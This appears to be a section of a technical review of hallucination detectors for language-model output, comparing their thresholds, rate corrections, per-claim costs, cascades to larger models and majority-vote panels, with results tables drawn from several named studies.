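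Whether a detector is useful when most of its flags are wrong depends on what happens to the flagged claims. An editor who checks only flagged claims reads 171 out of 1,000 and finds 14 of the 20 errors. One in 12 of the claims she reads is an error, compared with one in 50 without the detector, so it saves her time if missing six errors is tolerable. A system that automatically deletes flagged sentences would delete 157 good sentences to remove 14 bad ones. Blocking every answer that contains a flag is worse still, because an answer of ten supported sentences has only a 17% chance of getting through if the detector's errors are independent.

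Averages also hide large differences between kinds of text. If 8% of claims are unsupported, 48% of the claims Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flags would actually be unsupported at its error rates on RAGTruth's recent news, but only 11% at its error rates on ExpertQA. Users therefore need to know a detector's error rates on their own kind of text.

### What a different threshold buys and costs

An operator can reduce false alarms by lowering the threshold, so that the detector flags only claims with very low scores. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate from 16% to 2% but also cuts the catch rate from 70% to 35%. If 20 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, the detector would flag about 27 claims, seven of them correctly. A newsroom with time to check 30 claims might prefer this, although the detector would miss 13 unsupported claims. A hospital might instead raise the threshold and accept more false alarms.

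If a detector's score were a reliable probability that the claim is supported, the best threshold would follow from the costs of the two errors:

threshold = cost of a miss ÷ (cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag every claim whose probability of being supported is below 0.9. This threshold assumes accurate probabilities, and real scores are less dependable. Do Rosario and Atef found that 29% of the claims to which Jev gave about a 5% chance of being supported were in fact supported. In their sample, 60% of all claims were supported. In text where nearly all claims are supported, the share among such low-scoring claims would probably be higher than 29%.

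No sensible threshold would catch some errors, either. Jev was wrong on ten claims for which its reported certainty rounded to 100%. *MiniCheck* notes that most older detectors return scores near the ends of the range. Changing the threshold therefore often makes little difference with those detectors.

Another option is to let the detector abstain. Do Rosario and Atef accepted Jev's chosen label only when its probability met a cut-off. The table below shows the results for several cut-offs. The two right-hand columns cover only the claims for which Jev's label was accepted. Jev's size is undisclosed.

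| Claims answered | Passed claims that are supported | Unsupported claims missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.1% | 23.2% |
| 82.8% | 87.4% | 18.7% |
| 55.8% | 91.3% | 10.7% |
| 35.2% | 97.1% | 2.1% |

With the strictest cut-off, Jev missed only 2% of the unsupported claims it judged, but it left almost two thirds of all claims for a person or another system to check.

### Correcting an estimated hallucination rate

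A developer who wants to know how often a writing model hallucinates doesn't need every label to be right, only the total. With 20 unsupported claims in 1,000, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B would flag 17.1% of the claims, more than eight times the true rate. If the developer knows the detector's error rates, a simple formula can undo the distortion:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

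Here that gives (17.1 − 16.0) ÷ (69.4 − 16.0) = 2.1%, close to the true 2%. But the method, known as adjusted counts, is sensitive to small changes in the false-alarm rate. If the detector's false-alarm rate on the new text is 14% instead of 16%, it flags 15.1% of the claims, and the formula gives a hallucination rate of −1.7%.

Godbole and Jia tested Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B with this formula and with two ways of tuning the threshold. Their test data, RAGTruth, contains text written by six models. They used the human labels for one model's text to set the correction, applied it to the other five, and repeated this with each model in turn. The table shows the average error in the estimated hallucination rate, in percentage points.

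| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Adjusted counts | Threshold tuned to match the labelled rate | Threshold tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN news | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to web questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business data from Yelp | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Choosing the threshold at which the detector flags as many claims as the annotators did was the only method that helped on all four parts. Misses and false alarms then roughly cancel out. Tuning for balanced accuracy can give a good threshold for finding errors, but it made every estimate of how many there are worse, probably because it gives the few unsupported claims as much weight as the many supported ones and so accepts many false alarms.

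Adjusting the counts made three of the four estimates worse. The formula needs an accurate catch rate, which is hard to measure when a good writing model makes few unsupported claims. If 2% of claims are unsupported, a labelled sample of 500 contains about ten, so the catch rate has a margin of error of nearly 30 points. When Godbole and Jia calibrated the formula on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the writing model with the fewest errors, the average error on CNN news grew to 65.6 points. They advise against using the best writing model to calibrate it. Some detectors return only labels, so they have no threshold to tune.

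Even the best method had a worst-case error of 13.1 points on the Yelp data, so it can't reliably separate two writing models whose rates differ by a few points. A safer method is to label fresh random samples of both the flagged and the passed claims from each model. The hallucination rate is then the share flagged times the error rate among flagged claims, plus the share passed times the error rate among passed claims. This method doesn't assume the detector behaves the same way on new text. The sample of passed claims matters because, in the 2% example, the passed claims contain six of the 20 errors.

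### What a check costs

In 2024 the main argument for small detectors was their low price. *MiniCheck* reports that checking the 13,000 claims in the original LLM-AggreFact test set cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with the Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck, which is the source of the widely quoted 400-fold saving. The $0.24 covers about 18 minutes on a rented graphics processor at $0.80 an hour, with no idle time. The saving over weaker commercial models was much smaller. GPT-3.5 cost $4.75, about 20 times as much as MiniCheck.

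Frontier prices for this task have hardly changed since. GPT-4 costs about $8.20 per thousand claims, and Do Rosario and Atef put GPT-6 Astra at $8.93 in September 2026. But decision models have made hosted checking very cheap, and Jev costs less than five cents per thousand claims, 187 times less than Astra. Liu and colleagues recorded the costs below on whole RAGTruth answers, at list prices. None of these models is known to be small.

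| Model | Cost per 1,000 answers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Decider | $0.03 | 82.7% |
| Liquid's d1 | $0.07 | 75.8% |
| Jev | $0.08 | 82.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna, used as a decision model | $0.16 | 64.0% |
| Clef | $0.41 | 68.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol (frontier) | $4.10 | 82.7% |

Price predicted accuracy poorly. Decider matched GPT-6 Sol at less than a hundredth of the cost, while Clef cost 12 times as much as Decider and scored 14 points lower. The decision models took between a quarter and two thirds of a second per answer, compared with two seconds for GPT-6 Sol.

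Running a small detector on a rented processor is no longer always the cheapest option. At the 2024 rate, the processor costs $19.20 a day whether or not it is busy. For a company that checks 50,000 claims a day, Astra would cost about $450 a day, MiniCheck on a rented processor about $19, and Jev $2.40. MiniCheck becomes cheaper than Jev only above roughly 400,000 checks a day, which one processor can handle.

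Another reason to run one's own detector is that providers can change or withdraw a hosted model, after which nobody can repeat an earlier test exactly. Hobbs and Hinson plan to replace the commercial models in their product with open-weight ones that they train and host themselves, partly for this reason.

When people review the flags, the model's price hardly matters. Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes to examine each doubtful claim. At that rate, the 171 flags in the 2% example would take more than 11 hours. Switching from Jev to Astra adds about $9 per thousand claims, which is worth paying if it saves even half an hour of checking. But a stricter frontier model can raise more false alarms and add work. Low prices matter most when software acts on the labels without human review, or when there are enormous numbers of claims.

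### Passing uncertain claims to a larger model

If a cheap model knows when it is likely to be wrong, it can answer the easy claims and pass the rest to an expensive one. Engineers call this a cascade. Its cost is roughly

cost per claim = cheap check + share passed on × expensive check

Do Rosario and Atef simulated a cascade from Jev to GPT-6 Astra, using the verdicts from their paired comparison of the two models on 495 claims. They chose the confidence cut-off on four fifths of the claims, applied it to the remaining fifth, and repeated this with many different splits. On average, Jev passed 29.9% of the claims to GPT-6 Astra.

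| Set-up | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims missed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |

The cascade cost a third as much as Astra and scored about the same, with a 95% interval for the difference from 3.9 points worse to 4.2 points better. Jev's confidence contributed little to this result. When the researchers instead chose at random which 30.9% of the claims to pass to Astra, the cascade cost $2.81 and scored 73.4%, a score they also could not distinguish from Astra's.

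Jev and Astra had nearly equal scores on their own, so almost any mixture of their verdicts should score about the same. Choosing claims by confidence beat choosing them at random at all six budgets tested, by 0.7 to 2.5 points, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

The cascade missed more errors than Astra because it accepts Jev's verdict whenever Jev is confident, even if the verdict is wrong. Sending 64.8% of the claims to Astra reduced the misses to Astra's level, but this cost $6.43 per thousand claims and eliminated most of the saving.

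The cascade cost 61 times as much as Jev alone and gained 0.8 points of balanced accuracy, which could easily be chance. It also missed fewer unsupported claims, though the evidence for that is borderline. On these figures, Jev alone is the best choice for someone who cares only about balanced accuracy, someone who cares mostly about misses has a reason to pay for Astra, and the cascade suits only people whose priorities fall in between.

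A perfect router would do much better. If Jev had passed exactly the claims it got wrong, about a fifth of the total, to the larger model, the cascade would have scored 82.9% at $1.60 per thousand claims. Real confidence scores fall well short of perfect routing. Jev's had an AUC of only 0.72 for identifying its wrong verdicts, where guessing gives 0.5.

Published results for cascades also tend to be inflated when researchers choose the cut-off on the same claims they use for scoring. Do Rosario and Atef measured this effect on their own data. When they chose the cut-off this way, the cascade appeared to score 75.8% at a cost of $1.62, which is 1.7 points higher and over a dollar cheaper than when they chose it on separate claims.

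Liu and colleagues also combined decision models, letting the most accurate one answer first and passing the cases it was least confident about to the next. On whole RAGTruth answers, the best set-up began with Decider and scored 84.6%, about two points above both Decider alone and GPT-6 Sol, at 1% to 3% of GPT-6 Sol's cost. Choosing the cut-offs on separate data lowered the scores by at most half a point. Decider alone misses many hallucinated answers but rarely raises a false alarm, so lowering its threshold for flagging an answer might have achieved some of the same gain without a second model.

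The gain did not carry over to every task. Passing claims to a larger model did not help with contradictions within a text. On failures to follow instructions, it added only 0.7 points and left the cascade seven points behind GPT-6 Sol. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev on grading answers against written criteria and found that Jev and larger language models often made the same errors, which a cascade can't correct.

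### Letting several small models vote

Taking a majority vote among several small models is another way to make up for the weakness of each one. In theory, if three detectors are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time, and with nine such detectors it is right 95% of the time. If all nine make the same errors, the vote is right only 75% of the time, the same as a single detector.

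The best result for small models comes from RAIM, Onofri and Di Pietro's panel of ten, which came within about 2.9 points of a frontier model. Hobbs and Hinson report that it did so at about 1/64 of the price, even with ten checks per claim. But if the frontier model cost as much as Astra, the panel would still cost about 14 cents per thousand claims, nearly three times as much as Jev.

Ten models should have gained far more than this if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far such errors overlap. They took five open-weight models with roughly four to nine billion parameters, gave each two different prompts, and treated the results as ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They converted this into an equivalent number of independent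 judges:

equivalent number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × average correlation]

For ten judges, the formula gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent judges. If the average correlation stays at 0.206, even an unlimited number of judges is worth fewer than five independent ones. This number measures the statistical evidence in the votes and doesn't directly predict how often the majority is right.

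Changing the prompt did little to make the errors more independent. On the main dataset, judges with the same style of prompt shared no more errors than judges with different styles. Stronger models were not more independent either. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (sizes undisclosed) were right about 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of frontier and small models was much lower, at 0.07, but a mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three frontier models voting by themselves (93.3%).

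Hossain and colleagues had the judges choose the better of two responses, so the exact correlations may not apply to checking claims against documents. But detectors probably share errors on that task too. All five that Godbole and Jia tested tended to pass false claims that copied the source's wording, and a majority vote can't fix a mistake that most of the panel makes.

On whole RAGTruth answers, Liu and colleagues found that a majority vote of the three best decision models did worse than Decider, the best of the three, did alone. The third model, d1, was clearly weaker than Decider and Jev, and an equal vote lets two models overrule a better one. Calling the third model only when the first two disagreed gave identical verdicts at about half the cost, because the third vote can't change the outcome when the first two agree.

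RAIM uses learned weights instead of equal votes. It also uses the models' outputs to test whether the panel is likely to beat its best member, which helps an operator decide whether the other nine are worth running.

Agreement between models can still help identify claims that need no further checking. In Hobbs and Hinson's product, two decision models both judged with high confidence that 5,911 of the 29,320 benchmark claims were supported. They were correct on 98.7% of these, letting through only 74 unsupported claims. But the two models settled just a fifth of the benchmark claims, and the product sent nearly all the others to its frontier model.
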